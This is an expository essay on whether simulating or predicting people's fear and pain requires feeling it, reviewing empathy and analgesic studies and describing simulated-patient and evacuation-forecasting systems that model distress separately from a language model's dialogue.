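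An exaggerated forecast of panic could also put people in danger. The Fire Adapted Communities Learning Network reports that some US emergency responders hesitate to send early warnings because they expect people to panic. It says panic is extremely rare in wildfires, even when people are anxious. A simulator that wrongly predicted panic would give responders another reason to wait, leaving residents less time to get out.

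## People who judge pain and fear they do not feel

FLARE, the wildfire forecaster, describes how threatened residents felt without simulating a frightened person. People do something similar every day. A nurse who is in no pain can look at a man cradling his wrist and guess that he is in severe pain and won't let anyone move his arm.

A nurse assessing a distressed man first recognizes his distress, then rates its intensity, then predicts what he will do. These are different tasks, but studies of empathy often treat them as one. Experiments suggest that people can often recognize distress without feeling it. People whose own pain has been dulled tend to rate other people's pain lower, though this result has not always replicated. Hardly any of the experiments test predictions of what a distressed person will do, although most simulations are meant to make such predictions.

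### Two accounts of how people predict each other

According to theory-theory, people predict each other by applying knowledge about minds. This knowledge might consist of general laws or a jumble of rules of thumb, and people may not be aware that they have it. The nurse might know that people with broken bones guard them, and conclude that this man will too.

According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, quote the philosopher Jane Heal's comparison with a wind tunnel, where engineers learn how an aircraft will behave by testing a model of the same shape. To predict whether a friend will accept a job, you imagine having the offer and your friend's beliefs and desires. You make a decision from these pretend inputs and expect your friend to make the same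 one.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman extends the idea of simulation to emotions. Nichols, Stich and colleagues explain in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996) that, in his account, pretend beliefs enter the system that normally produces a person's emotions, and the system produces a real emotion. If people understand grief this way, they have to grieve a little to understand it. An artificial predictor that worked the same way would need some of the distress that a welfare rule is supposed to prevent.

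Nichols and colleagues also describe an alternative to simulation that is based on knowledge. If John's dog has died, Mark can remember the death of his own dog, and the memory makes him sad without his pretending anything. So even if simulation theory is wrong, people may need to feel some grief to understand it. Mark would avoid the sadness only if he could work out John's state from facts about people and their dogs.

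People can also predict a reaction by putting themselves in the same situation. Stich and Nichols give the example of taking a psychoactive drug to find out how it will affect someone else. Nobody disputes that this can work, but it is often impractical, for example, for predicting what Martha will do when she learns that her house has burned down. The distinction between experiencing a situation and imagining it is important in experiments on pain, because participants often judge a shock they have just received.

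Many researchers now think people use both knowledge and simulation. In a philosophy thesis, *Understanding Other Conscious Minds*, Alonso (2019) calls this hybrid view the dominant one. The harder question is which method people use for which predictions.

### The lottery-ticket experiments

Nichols and colleagues argue against simulation theory by looking at the mistakes people make when predicting what others will do. If people predict by simulation, they can go wrong only because their decision-making differs from the other person's or because they give it the wrong pretend inputs. Theory-theory allows for a third kind of mistake, because people may not know about some quirk of human behavior. Nichols and colleagues therefore looked for a quirk that affects nearly everyone but few people know about.

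Stich and Nichols chose an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer had reported in 1975. Langer sold $1 tickets in a football pool to office workers and let only some of them choose their ticket. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, people who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. When Stich and Nichols described this experiment to students, they wrongly predicted no significant difference between the two groups.

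Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris replied that the students had the wrong inputs. Each office worker had experienced only one condition and had owned the ticket for days, whereas the students heard about both conditions within a minute or two. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism and designed a fairer test with their colleagues.

In the new version, 30 people received a ticket for a $30 lottery before a five-minute grammar task. Those who chose their ticket later asked $6.29 for it on average, and those who didn't asked $1.60. The researchers then showed other people a video of someone going through the procedure and asked them to predict his price. In the video, 38 observers saw him choose a ticket and 39 saw him get one without choosing. Several people in each group predicted very high prices. After the researchers discarded predictions above $15, the averages were $4.62 among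 those who saw him choose and $3.47 among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

The observers came from the same population as the ticket holders, so their decision-making was probably similar. They had also watched the whole procedure, and those interviewed afterwards remembered correctly whether the man had chosen his ticket. Nichols and colleagues conclude that the observers were wrong because they relied on knowledge that didn't include Langer's effect.

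A simulationist could still attribute the failure to the inputs, since watching a man choose a ticket isn't the same as choosing one. The observers may also have detected part of the effect. Their predictions differed by $1.15 in the right direction, about a quarter of the real difference of $4.69, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this from chance. The real difference was based on only 15 people in each group.

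Another reply is that people simulate some mental processes and not others. Heal warns that researchers must settle this separately for each kind of mental state. If people simulate, quirks of their own minds should sometimes appear in their predictions, and Alonso describes an experiment in which this happened. Participants judged whether a person in a picture could see an object, and their speed depended on which side of that person's view the object was on. People process one side of their own visual field better than the other, so the participants were probably imagining the scene from the other person's position.

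Fear could be more like seeing than like pricing a lottery ticket, but the ticket experiments can't show this because nobody in them was distressed. Unlike in the studies of pain, though, the researchers could compare the predictions with what people really did.

### Judging torture without being in pain

Research on the hot–cold empathy gap suggests that people in a comfortable, or "cold", state tend to misjudge how much a "hot" state such as pain, hunger or fear would affect them or others. They do so even though most people have been in pain and remember it. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) note in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* that people often make a decision while pain is distant and reverse it when the pain is about to start.

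In four experiments reported in *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein had some participants feel a mild version of the pain that an interrogation tactic causes. These participants were more likely than those who weren't in pain to call the tactic torture or unethical. This matters in law because legal definitions of torture usually depend on how severe the pain is, and the people who apply them are presumably comfortable at the time.

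The gap alone doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. People who feel fine may underestimate the pain of torture, and people in pain may overestimate it. Calling a tactic unethical is also a moral judgment, and being in pain could make someone more sympathetic to a prisoner without changing how much pain they think the prisoner feels.

This is still a problem for the idea that knowledge is enough. The comfortable participants had presumably been in pain before, but remembering it didn't lead them to the same verdict as people who were in pain. If calm simulated people have the same limitation, a simulated official who reviews interrogation methods might approve too many. That could match what real officials do, since they are also calm when they decide. A simulated prisoner who predicted while calm how long he could hold out would be a less accurate guide to what a real prisoner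 would do.

### Placebos and painkillers

Experimenters can also reduce people's pain and test whether this changes how they judge other people's pain. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) did this with 102 people in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*. About half took an inactive pill that they believed was a strong painkiller. In a brain scanner, participants received electric shocks and saw another person receive them. They rated their own pain, the other person's pain and how unpleasant it was to see the other person shocked.

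All three ratings were lower in the placebo group. Activity was also lower in brain areas that respond both to a person's own pain and to seeing someone else's. In a second experiment, 50 people took the placebo painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. The naltrexone group gave higher ratings on all three questions, as if the placebo had stopped working.

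Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, later tested naltrexone without a supposed painkiller. Each of 35 people took naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another, without knowing what either was for. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain, but it reduced it. The table gives the changes as values of Cohen's d:

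| Rating | Placebo painkiller (102 people) | Naltrexone added to placebo painkiller (50 people) | Naltrexone alone (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pain | −0.79 | +0.62 | −0.43 |
| The other person's pain | −0.52 | +0.70 | −0.21 |
| Unpleasantness of seeing it | −0.44 | +0.63 | −0.36 |

The −0.21 could be due to chance. The last column also compares people with themselves, so its values aren't strictly comparable with the others. Still, all three ratings moved in the same direction each time, even when that direction surprised the researchers.

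This looks like good evidence for simulation, but people may have used their own pain to judge how strong the shocks were. Rütgen and colleagues' participants felt the shocks themselves, and those who felt less pain had reason to think the shocks were weak. Similarly, a cook with calloused hands who still understands burns might misjudge a hot plate and tell someone it isn't hot.

The cook could correct the mistake by remembering the callouses. Rütgen and colleagues gave their participants a similar chance by telling them that the placebo treatment did not change the other person's pain, but the placebo group still rated that person's pain lower. Their own experience apparently influenced their judgment despite this information. This is some evidence for simulation, although people also fail to correct for many other things they know.

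### Attempts to repeat the result

Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the placebo studies they build on all come from their own laboratory in Vienna and still need independent replication. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* (2021) reports a partial failure to replicate. A placebo reduced people's own pain but not their ratings of someone else's, although it slightly reduced how unpleasant they found the other person's pain.

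The Vienna laboratory also had a negative result. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, applied a fake anesthetic gel to the right hands of 45 people and showed them pictures of injured hands. If people judge an injury by simulating it in the matching part of their own body, they should have reacted less to injured right hands than to injured left ones. Neither their ratings nor their brain activity showed this difference. An exploratory analysis found a general effect of the placebo on empathy, but the study had no untreated group for comparison.

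Real painkillers have given mixed results too. In two experiments at Ohio State University, 80 and 114 students drank either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, or a placebo. They then read about people who had, for example, cut a finger or lost a father. In both experiments, students who took acetaminophen found the stories less distressing. In the first, they also thought the people with physical injuries were in less pain, but in the second, they rated the pain in the stories about as high as the placebo group did.

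The students in the second experiment also heard unpleasant blasts of noise and then imagined another participant hearing them. Acetaminophen made the noise less unpleasant for the students and lowered their ratings of the other person's pain. The change in their own discomfort statistically accounted for the drug's effect on those ratings, but not for its effects on their reactions to the stories. This fits the example of the cook, because the students could go by their own discomfort when judging the noise but not when judging a father's death.

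Across both experiments, the drug affected the students' own distress (0.47, on a scale similar to d) about twice as much as their ratings of other people's pain (0.23). So the students could feel noticeably less upset while judging the pain only a little differently. A simulator might likewise be able to lose much of its distress but only a little accuracy about how much something hurts.

Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, gave 127 people sugar or the same dose of acetaminophen and showed them pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. The acetaminophen group's average ratings were lower, but the differences could be due to chance. A further analysis found that men who took the drug saw less pain in the pictures than men who took sugar, while women's ratings didn't differ between the two groups.

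The study by Vojcek and colleagues was too small to rule out an effect on pain ratings of the size found in Ohio. By the formula used for the trial of crisis counselors, reliably detecting that effect (0.23) takes about 296 people per group, and the study had only 127 in total. Detecting the drop in distress found in Ohio (0.47) takes about 71 per group, so the study had a reasonable chance of detecting a drop of that size.

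### People born unable to feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have felt little or none, so studying them is a better test of whether knowledge can replace experience than studying people given a placebo. A placebo dulls pain for an hour or so in someone who has felt it all their life. Danziger and colleagues studied a group of people with the condition in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006).

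When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients rated the pain about as high as other people did. They were also about as likely to infer pain from someone's face. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, they rated the pain lower on average than other people did, and their ratings varied more.

The patients could presumably learn from other people that a broken leg is very painful, and an observer can learn a lot from a grimace without ever having felt pain. A silent clip of an unfamiliar injury is harder to judge, because the patient has to work out how much it would hurt. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but the researchers found no such link in the comparison group. Some patients may therefore have made up for the missing experience by thinking harder about the other person or by drawing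 on other unpleasant feelings.

A later brain-scanning study by Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron supports this. According to the British Psychological Society, patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire showed more activity in brain areas that people use to take another person's perspective. The comparison group did not show this relationship. The researchers thought the patients might use emotional perspective-taking to compensate because they could not simulate the pain itself.

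Patients who have never felt pain can still be frightened or bereaved, so they may have understood a stranger's injury partly through emotions that a broad distress restriction would also remove. The students who convincingly faked an injury on a questionnaire had a similar advantage, since most of them probably had some symptoms already. Neither group shows how well a predictor would do if it had never felt anything unpleasant.

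### Fear and where a person looks

Some evidence for simulation comes from brain damage. Alonso describes Goldman's argument that damage to certain brain areas can leave people less able both to feel an emotion and to recognize it in others. If people recognize fear by running their own fear system, damage to that system should make it harder both to feel fear and to recognize it in others.

The impairments can also occur together for another reason. In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005), Adolphs and colleagues studied a woman whose amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, was damaged on both sides. She had trouble recognizing fear in faces, and she didn't look at people's eyes in the usual way. Wide eyes are the main sign of fear in a face, and when the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fear normally.

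The instruction did not repair her amygdala. She evidently knew enough to recognize fear but hadn't been gathering the information she needed. A researcher who tested her only once, without the instruction, could easily have concluded that people have to feel fear to recognize it.

A restricted simulator could fail in the same way. A simulated husband who doesn't recognize his wife's terror may have lost the ability to understand it, or he may be paying too little attention to what she says. Prompting the model to consider how frightened she is might fix the inattention but not the lost ability.

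The recovery shows that a person whose amygdala is too damaged to direct attention normally can still recognize fear. But the evidence comes from one woman looking at photographs of faces, and being able to name an expression doesn't mean she could say how frightened someone was or whether they would run. The recovery also doesn't show that she was unable to feel fear of any kind.

### Brain patterns for felt and observed pain

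Brain scans have been important evidence for simulation, because some of the same areas become active when people feel pain and when they see it. But those areas also respond to many other things. Krishnan and colleagues looked instead at detailed patterns of activity across the brain. They applied painful heat to the forearms and feet of 28 people, then showed them photographs of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to them.

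The researchers used one pattern that earlier work had developed for felt pain and built another for observed pain. A pattern gives each small region of the brain a weight, and its response is a weighted sum:

response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here each a is the activity in a region and each w is its weight. For every participant, the researchers checked whether the response was stronger for the most intense pain than for the least intense. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

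| Pattern | Correct for felt pain | Correct for observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Observed pain | 64% | 100% |

The 32% and 64% could both be due to chance, so neither pattern could reliably distinguish intense from mild pain of the other kind. The two sets of weights had a correlation of −0.03, so they were about as unrelated as Claude's separate directions for a speaker's own emotion and the other person's. The observed-pain pattern was also unrelated to patterns for romantic rejection and for general negative emotion.

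Participants had tried to imagine the injuries happening to them, yet the felt-pain pattern was no stronger for worse injuries. This counts against the idea that people judge an injury by recreating the pain. In another study, of 15 people who only observed the injuries, the felt-pain pattern was stronger for real shocks than for pictures in every participant. The observed-pain pattern was stronger for pictures in 73% of them, which is not reliably better than chance with so few people.

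Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss something the two kinds of pain share, because they built each pattern to predict only one kind. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later analysis of brain patterns that found shared activity in part of the insula, an area deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes the possibility that this shared activity reflects arousal or unpleasant feelings in general rather than pain.

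That possibility would be of little help to someone designing a welfare rule, because people who feel bad while judging an injury are in some distress even if they don't recreate the pain. The participants could feel pain normally, so their ability to judge the pictures may have depended on pain they had felt in the past, even if they weren't feeling it in the scanner.

### Which task each study tests

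The studies differ in what they asked people to do and in whether there was a correct answer:

| Study | Task | What the researchers compared the judgments with |
|---|---|---|
| Nichols and colleagues | Predicting behavior, without distress | Prices that real people asked for |
| *What Constitutes Torture?* | Judging severity and ethics | Judgments by people in a different state |
| Rütgen and colleagues | Rating pain | Ratings by people in a different state |
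| *Is pain the price of empathy?* | Recognizing and rating pain | Judgments by people who feel pain |
| Adolphs and colleagues | Recognizing fear | The emotion shown in each face |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Rating pain | Brain activity |

Most of the rating studies show that judgments changed, but not that they became less accurate. In Braunstein and colleagues' experiment, the other person was working with the researchers and only supposedly received shocks, so the people who gave lower ratings may have been closer to the truth.

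Even a real error in rating may be easy to correct. Suppose the true pain of three patients is 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and a nurse who has taken a painkiller rates them 2, 4 and 6. The nurse still knows who needs help first, and adding 1 to each rating removes the error. If the nurse instead rates them 4, 2 and 6, the average is the same but the order is wrong, and no single adjustment to all the ratings will fix it. The painkiller studies mainly report changes in averages. Ratings from people born without pain are more variable, which hints at errors in order, but they could also vary because those people disagreed with one another.

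How well people rate pain may not show how well they predict behavior. A nurse might underrate the man's pain and still know that he won't let anyone touch his wrist, because people with broken wrists rarely do. Another might rate his pain accurately but not foresee that he'll leave the hospital because he is afraid of surgery. None of these studies tested prediction directly by asking people in different physical or emotional states what someone in pain or danger did next, then checking their answers against records.

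A language model may not have the same limits as a person. Acetaminophen dulls a feeling in someone who still has a lifetime of knowledge about pain. Steering or training a model could weaken both its knowledge of distress and its tendency to express it, which might reduce its accuracy more than a painkiller reduces a person's. But a model learns from far more descriptions of fear and grief than anyone could read, so it may be able to infer from them what people have to feel in order to understand. Alonso argues that people need simulation to represent what an experience is like, but accepts that a being with a more advanced theory of mind might not.

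## Simulators that calculate distress separately from the dialogue

If knowledge can replace feeling, a designer could write some of that knowledge into the simulator. One component would calculate the simulated person's state, and a language model would only put that state into words. The questionnaire profiles that improved simulated patients also supplied the patient's state from outside the language model, but those profiles stayed fixed. The designs described here update the state during the conversation.

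Simulators that calculate distress separately from the dialogue seem to make simulated people more realistic, but they do little to satisfy a welfare rule, because a language model still has to write as someone in distress. Systems that predict what a person will feel or do without writing dialogue come much closer to satisfying it.

### A network of symptoms

Psychological network theory explains behavior by how thoughts, feelings and symptoms trigger one another. For example, an anxious man may avoid talking about his problems, which isolates him and makes him more anxious. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) bases simulated clients on this theory. Each client has a network whose nodes are outside events, thoughts, emotions, actions and bodily sensations, and whose arrows show which nodes cause, trigger or reinforce others. One language model, the Observer, creates the network from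 a written profile. Another, the Actor, receives the network and plays the client.

Victoria, a client in their dataset, is a 23-year-old with post-traumatic stress after a car accident. Her network includes the accident, the thought that she was in danger, fear, avoidance, trouble traveling and missed work. Suppose a trainee asks how her week has been. An update could go like this, though the events of the week are invented:

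1. The Actor chooses a concrete event, such as a car braking hard behind Victoria on her way to work.
2. The event activates the thought that she is in danger.
3. The thought makes fear more likely, and fear makes avoidance more likely.
4. The Actor writes down the states that have just become active, here fear and avoidance.
5. It then writes Victoria's reply: "Someone braked right behind me on Tuesday. I turned around and went home."

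The Actor's instructions forbid clinical labels, so Victoria never calls herself "avoidant". Some links start out hidden, because patients don't always recognize or report them. If the link from danger to avoidance is hidden, Victoria might say only that she has missed work, until a question about the accident prompts her to say the rest.

The arrows in Victoria's network have no numbers, so they show that fear leads to avoidance but not how often. The Actor, the model playing her, selects which states are active at each turn. Her distress is therefore only partly separate from the dialogue, since the Observer sets out its structure in advance but the Actor works out the distress itself. The separation is more complete in the fear formula for pedestrians fleeing an attacker, which calculates fear by a fixed rule.

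Victoria has no single correct reply, so Li and colleagues trained the Actor to hold conversations that reveal the client's network. The Observer reads what the client said and tries to redraw the arrows. The score combines precision P, the share of redrawn arrows that are right, with recall R, the share of the target arrows that it found:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

If the target has ten arrows and the Observer draws eight, six of them correctly, then P = 0.75, R = 0.6 and the score is about 0.67. Training favors the Actor's higher-scoring conversations, which could make the simulated clients too easy to understand. A real patient may not know why he stopped driving, but the Actor scores better when a reader can work out the cause.

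### What the network adds

Li and colleagues compared SimAI with simpler versions, including the same small model with only a profile. GPT-5 rated the conversations from 1 to 5:

| What played the client | Authenticity | Behavioral realism |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with a profile | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Untrained model with a network from GPT-5 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Untrained model with a network from the Observer | 4.0 | 4.0 |
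| Trained Actor with a network from the Observer | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The Observer's network accounts for about half of the gain in realism, and training the Actor accounts for the rest. Nobody gave a profile-only model similar training, so some of the gain from training might not depend on networks.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees also tested SimAI. Each wrote a patient profile, then interviewed that patient for about 15 minutes as played by SimAI and three other simulators, without knowing which was which. SimAI had the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5), resemblance to people who seek help (4.47), readiness for training (4.40) and suitability for novices (4.20). One participant praised the short, exhausted replies of a severely depressed patient, such as "Numb" and "Not sure".

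SimAI scored lower than the best of the other simulators at staying in role (3.87 against 4.47) and at challenging the counselor (3.63 against 3.90). The second result is disappointing because simulated clients are often too easy to counsel. The other simulators lacked SimAI's network but also differed from it in other ways, so the human ratings can't show how much the network helped.

Li and colleagues warn that realistic conversations don't show that the networks match what drives real patients, or that practicing with SimAI makes anyone better at helping them. Suppose Victoria says only that she didn't get to work on Tuesday. She might be afraid of cars, or she might be exhausted from sleeping badly. Either explanation fits her reply and could seem realistic to a professional, but they lead to different predictions about whether she would go to work if a friend offered to take her by train.

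### Reactions and trust

The AI ratings of SimAI may also be a poor guide to realism. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a client that chooses an emotional reaction, such as feeling understood or scared, and then a behavior, before it replies. Without these steps, average ratings from people with a background in psychology fell from 4.15 to 3.55 out of 5 for realism, and from 3.82 to 2.98 for the quality of the client's resistance. But GPT-5.4, using the same guidelines, rated the version without the steps higher on all five measures.

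The human ratings are better evidence for a separate emotional step than SimAI's, because the rest of the simulator stayed the same. The disagreement also makes it hard to trust small differences found only by an AI judge.

PatientAct also scores trust, from 1 to 4, and this seems to matter even more. Trust starts at 2.5 and moves by 0.25 or 0.5 after an exchange, depending on how the therapist behaved. Each sensitive memory unlocks at a set level of trust. If a memory of childhood rejection requires a level of 3, two slightly helpful replies unlock it. A bad remark that lowers trust by 0.5 raises the number of replies needed to four, so a trainee has to repair the mistake.

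When Sabour and colleagues removed the trust limits, the human rating for realism fell to 3.32, lower than when they removed the emotional steps. A designer might therefore keep much of a simulated client's realism under a welfare rule by modeling trust and leaving out fear. But people often lose trust because something hurt or shamed them, so a simulated client who can't be hurt may have no believable reason to lose it.

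### A bullied child with beliefs and desires

*Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a simulator for training volunteers at a Dutch child helpline. It uses an older kind of design, in which rules track a character's beliefs, desires and intentions. The character is Lilo, a nine-year-old who is being bullied at school. When a volunteer asks how the bullying makes Lilo feel, the software recognizes the type of question and strengthens Lilo's belief that the volunteer can be trusted. The rules then select a reply, such as one saying that the bullying makes Lilo sad, which has four prewritten versions.

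The original simulator picks one of the four at random. The newer one gives all four to Meta's Llama 3.2, which writes a similar reply that fits the conversation. In a test, 37 adults rated Lilo's behavior as more human-like with Llama than without it (0.79 against 0.35, on a scale from −3 to 3), and 26 of them preferred the newer version.

SimAI added a network to a language model, but this experiment added a language model to a set of rules, so it can't show whether Lilo's beliefs and desires improve on plain prompting. The rules mainly give the designers control over Lilo's behavior. Lilo may leave if the volunteer skips a stage of the conversation, for instance by suggesting a solution before showing any empathy.

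The control doesn't cover messages the software fails to recognize. Llama answers these without example replies, and the software doesn't update Lilo's beliefs. If a volunteer says something hurtful that the designers didn't anticipate, Lilo might sound upset in the next reply but still trust the volunteer as much as before.

### Scores that reward distress

*EmoPatient* does include a comparison with plain prompting. Before each reply, a second language model called the Emotion Director reads the conversation and sets two levels from 1 to 5, one for the intensity of the patient's emotion and one for the patient's composure. GPT-5-mini then scored whole conversations for four signs of distress. These are the averages when GPT-4o-mini played 20 palliative-care patients:

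| Sign | Plain prompt | Fixed emotional instructions | Emotion Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 2.45 | 3.03 | 3.70 |
| Fear | 3.43 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Breaking down | 2.00 | 2.72 | 3.52 |
| Mixed feelings | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.62 |

These scores measure how strongly each sign appears, from 1 (absent) to 5 (dominant), although the paper calls them measures of emotional realism. A simulated patient who calmly asks about treatment would score 1 for shock, even though some real patients react that way, and a simulator that made every patient terrified would score 5 for fear.

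The Director can clearly make simulated patients more distressed, which is useful to a designer who knows how distressed they should be. The scores can't show whether this made the patients more like real ones. It may have made them less realistic, since other models playing patients already showed more fear than human role-players.

### The distress that remains

All of these designs represent distress, and in most of them a language model also enacts it. SimAI's Actor, for example, writes that fear is active and then speaks as a frightened Victoria. The model still enacts distress when part of the calculation happens outside it, and it may receive more precise instructions about what to enact.

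The separate step can even express the distress in the first person. In *SSR*, Lan, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained simulated patients to write an unspoken monologue before each reply. In one example, the patient thinks that people see depression as a sign of weakness, suspects those people are right and feels worse, but mentions only feeling down in the spoken reply. A filter on the spoken reply would not change the monologue.

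Simulators can also use a severity number to steer a model's internal activity directly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, simulated patients with problems such as poor memory by steering the model at randomly chosen tokens. At a severity of 0.3, each token has a 30% chance of being steered. Human raters scored these patients' interviews with an AI therapist 3.96 for authenticity, compared with 3.18 for the same model with a plain prompt. A similar control for fear might produce the moderately distressed patients that models otherwise simulate poorly. It would also create distress in the model's internal activity, which a restriction on steering is supposed to prevent.

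SimAI has a small restriction on distress. When a client is suicidal, the role-play prompt requires the thoughts to stay passive and vague, with no intent, plan or method. A trainee can practice asking Victoria, a simulated client, whether she has a plan, but Victoria will never have one if the model follows the prompt. Li and colleagues did not test the drawbacks of this rule.

The original version of Lilo comes closest to a conversation without enacted distress, since its software only selects sentences that people wrote earlier. The drop in human-likeness from 0.79 to 0.35 is a rough estimate of what this approach loses. Some of that drop came from poorer understanding of what volunteers wrote, so a designer could recover part of it by having a language model interpret their messages while keeping the prewritten replies. Al Owayyed and colleagues did not test that combination, and it would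 still have trouble with questions for which nobody had written a good answer.

### Predicting emotions from goals and outcomes

A simulator that writes no dialogue avoids the problem. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) predicted the emotions of players in a British game show. Two players each secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing.

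The model first infers from a player's choice what the player probably wanted and expected. It values each choice roughly as follows:

value = a × money − b × amount ahead of the other player − c × amount behind

The weights a, b and c differ between people. Someone who splits probably has a larger b than someone who steals. Further terms cover how players want to look to the audience. The model then compares the outcome with what the player wanted and expected, and uses these comparisons to calculate the strength of 20 emotions.

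Suppose Arthur chooses to split a $100,000 pot and thinks there is a 70% chance that Bella will split too. He expects 0.7 × $50,000 = $35,000. Bella steals, so he gets nothing, which is $35,000 less than he expected and $50,000 less than if she had split. He would also have won nothing if he had stolen, so at least as far as the money goes, he has more reason to resent Bella than to regret his own choice. People who imagine this outcome expect Arthur to feel disappointment, envy and contempt.

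The model calculates Arthur's envy from other numbers and generates no dialogue for him, which is about as far from enacting distress as a prediction of it can get. But Houlihan and colleagues fitted the model to observers' predictions and did not check what players felt. Observers can share the same error, as they did when predicting the prices people would ask for their lottery tickets. The researchers also had to specify what mattered in one simple game, and nobody could list the payoffs in a conversation about suicide as neatly.

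The model predicts how Arthur feels but not what he does about it. Sometimes the same kind of preference can predict an act directly, without a variable for anger. In the earlier bargaining example, Alice offers Bob $20 and keeps $61. If money has a weight of 1 and the $41 gap between them has a weight of c, accepting is worth 20 − 41c to Bob and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses when c is above about 0.49. But this formula leaves out Alice's earlier offers, which also affect whether Bob refuses. To include their effect, the model needs a variable that depends on them, whether it is anger or a lower opinion of Alice.

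### When past records are enough

A forecaster with good records may not need a variable for distress. In the invented town, a flood warning frightens 30 of 100 residents, and 38 leave. A model fitted to the number of people who left in several similar floods would predict the 38% rate. Fear affected those numbers, so the model includes its effect without representing anyone as afraid.

This works only while conditions stay the same. If the frightened share rises to 60%, the true rate becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, but the fitted model still predicts 38%, undercounting those who leave by 18 in every 100 people.

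Adding the height of the river might fix this. If the records include higher floods, the model can learn that 56% of people leave at that height, again without a variable for fear. The model would fail if the river were at its usual level but people were frightened by something missing from the records, such as a rumor that a dam is about to break.

A variable for fear could handle the rumor, but only if somebody can estimate how many people are afraid. With the same rates of leaving, the forecast is:

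rate = 0.2 + 0.6 × frightened share

If a simulator puts the frightened share at 90% instead of 60%, it predicts that 74% will leave, which is 18 points too high and as large an error as the fitted model's. Any estimate between 30% and 90% would give a smaller error. The estimate could come from a quick phone survey of how frightened the real residents are instead of from simulated people.

Even a perfect estimate doesn't help if the effect of fear changes. Suppose the flood closes the main bridge, so only 40% of the frightened residents can get out. The true rate is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 32%. The formula still gives 56%, while the fitted model's 38% happens to be closer.

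### Asking what someone would do

Language models can also make predictions in the third person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes prompting a model to answer as a person ("You are…") from prompting it to answer about one ("Think of…"). A forecaster could describe a resident and ask the model whether she would leave tonight, without having it speak as her. FLARE similarly described how residents judged a wildfire.

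The model then represents the resident's fear as someone else's state rather than enacting it. The difference inside the model may be smaller than it looks, because the emotion vectors that changed Claude's choices came from stories about other characters. A model may therefore use much the same representation to narrate desperation as to act on it, though a yes-or-no answer presumably requires less of that representation than a page of story. Third-person prediction also can't replace a simulated caller, who has to speak to the trainee.

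Some evidence suggests that models are more accurate in the third person. According to *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), an earlier study by Tak and Gratch found this for judgments about how people evaluate emotional situations. *CLASH* (2025), which tests how models judge high-stakes dilemmas from different people's perspectives, reports that models perform significantly worse when the questions are in the first person.

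Neither result shows that third-person prompts are better at predicting what distressed people do. A model can correctly judge what a frightened man would think is right and still mispredict what he does. A model describing him from outside could also repeat the mistakes that comfortable people make when they judge someone in pain.

A third-person prompt probably wouldn't make simulated people more varied. *Too Categorical to be Human* compares eight models with 72 people on 270 emotional situations. The models' ratings varied less across fearful situations than people's did, and the same was true of other emotions. This pattern remained when the researchers framed the task differently. A model could therefore label a resident as afraid without distinguishing her fear of drowning from her neighbor's fear of looters, which might keep him at home.

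No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of prompt on people in real danger. FLARE's wildfire surveys would make this fairly easy, because they record who left. Researchers could give one model each resident's survey answers twice, asking it once to play the resident and once to predict what the resident would do. They could then count how often each method was right, especially about the people who stayed.
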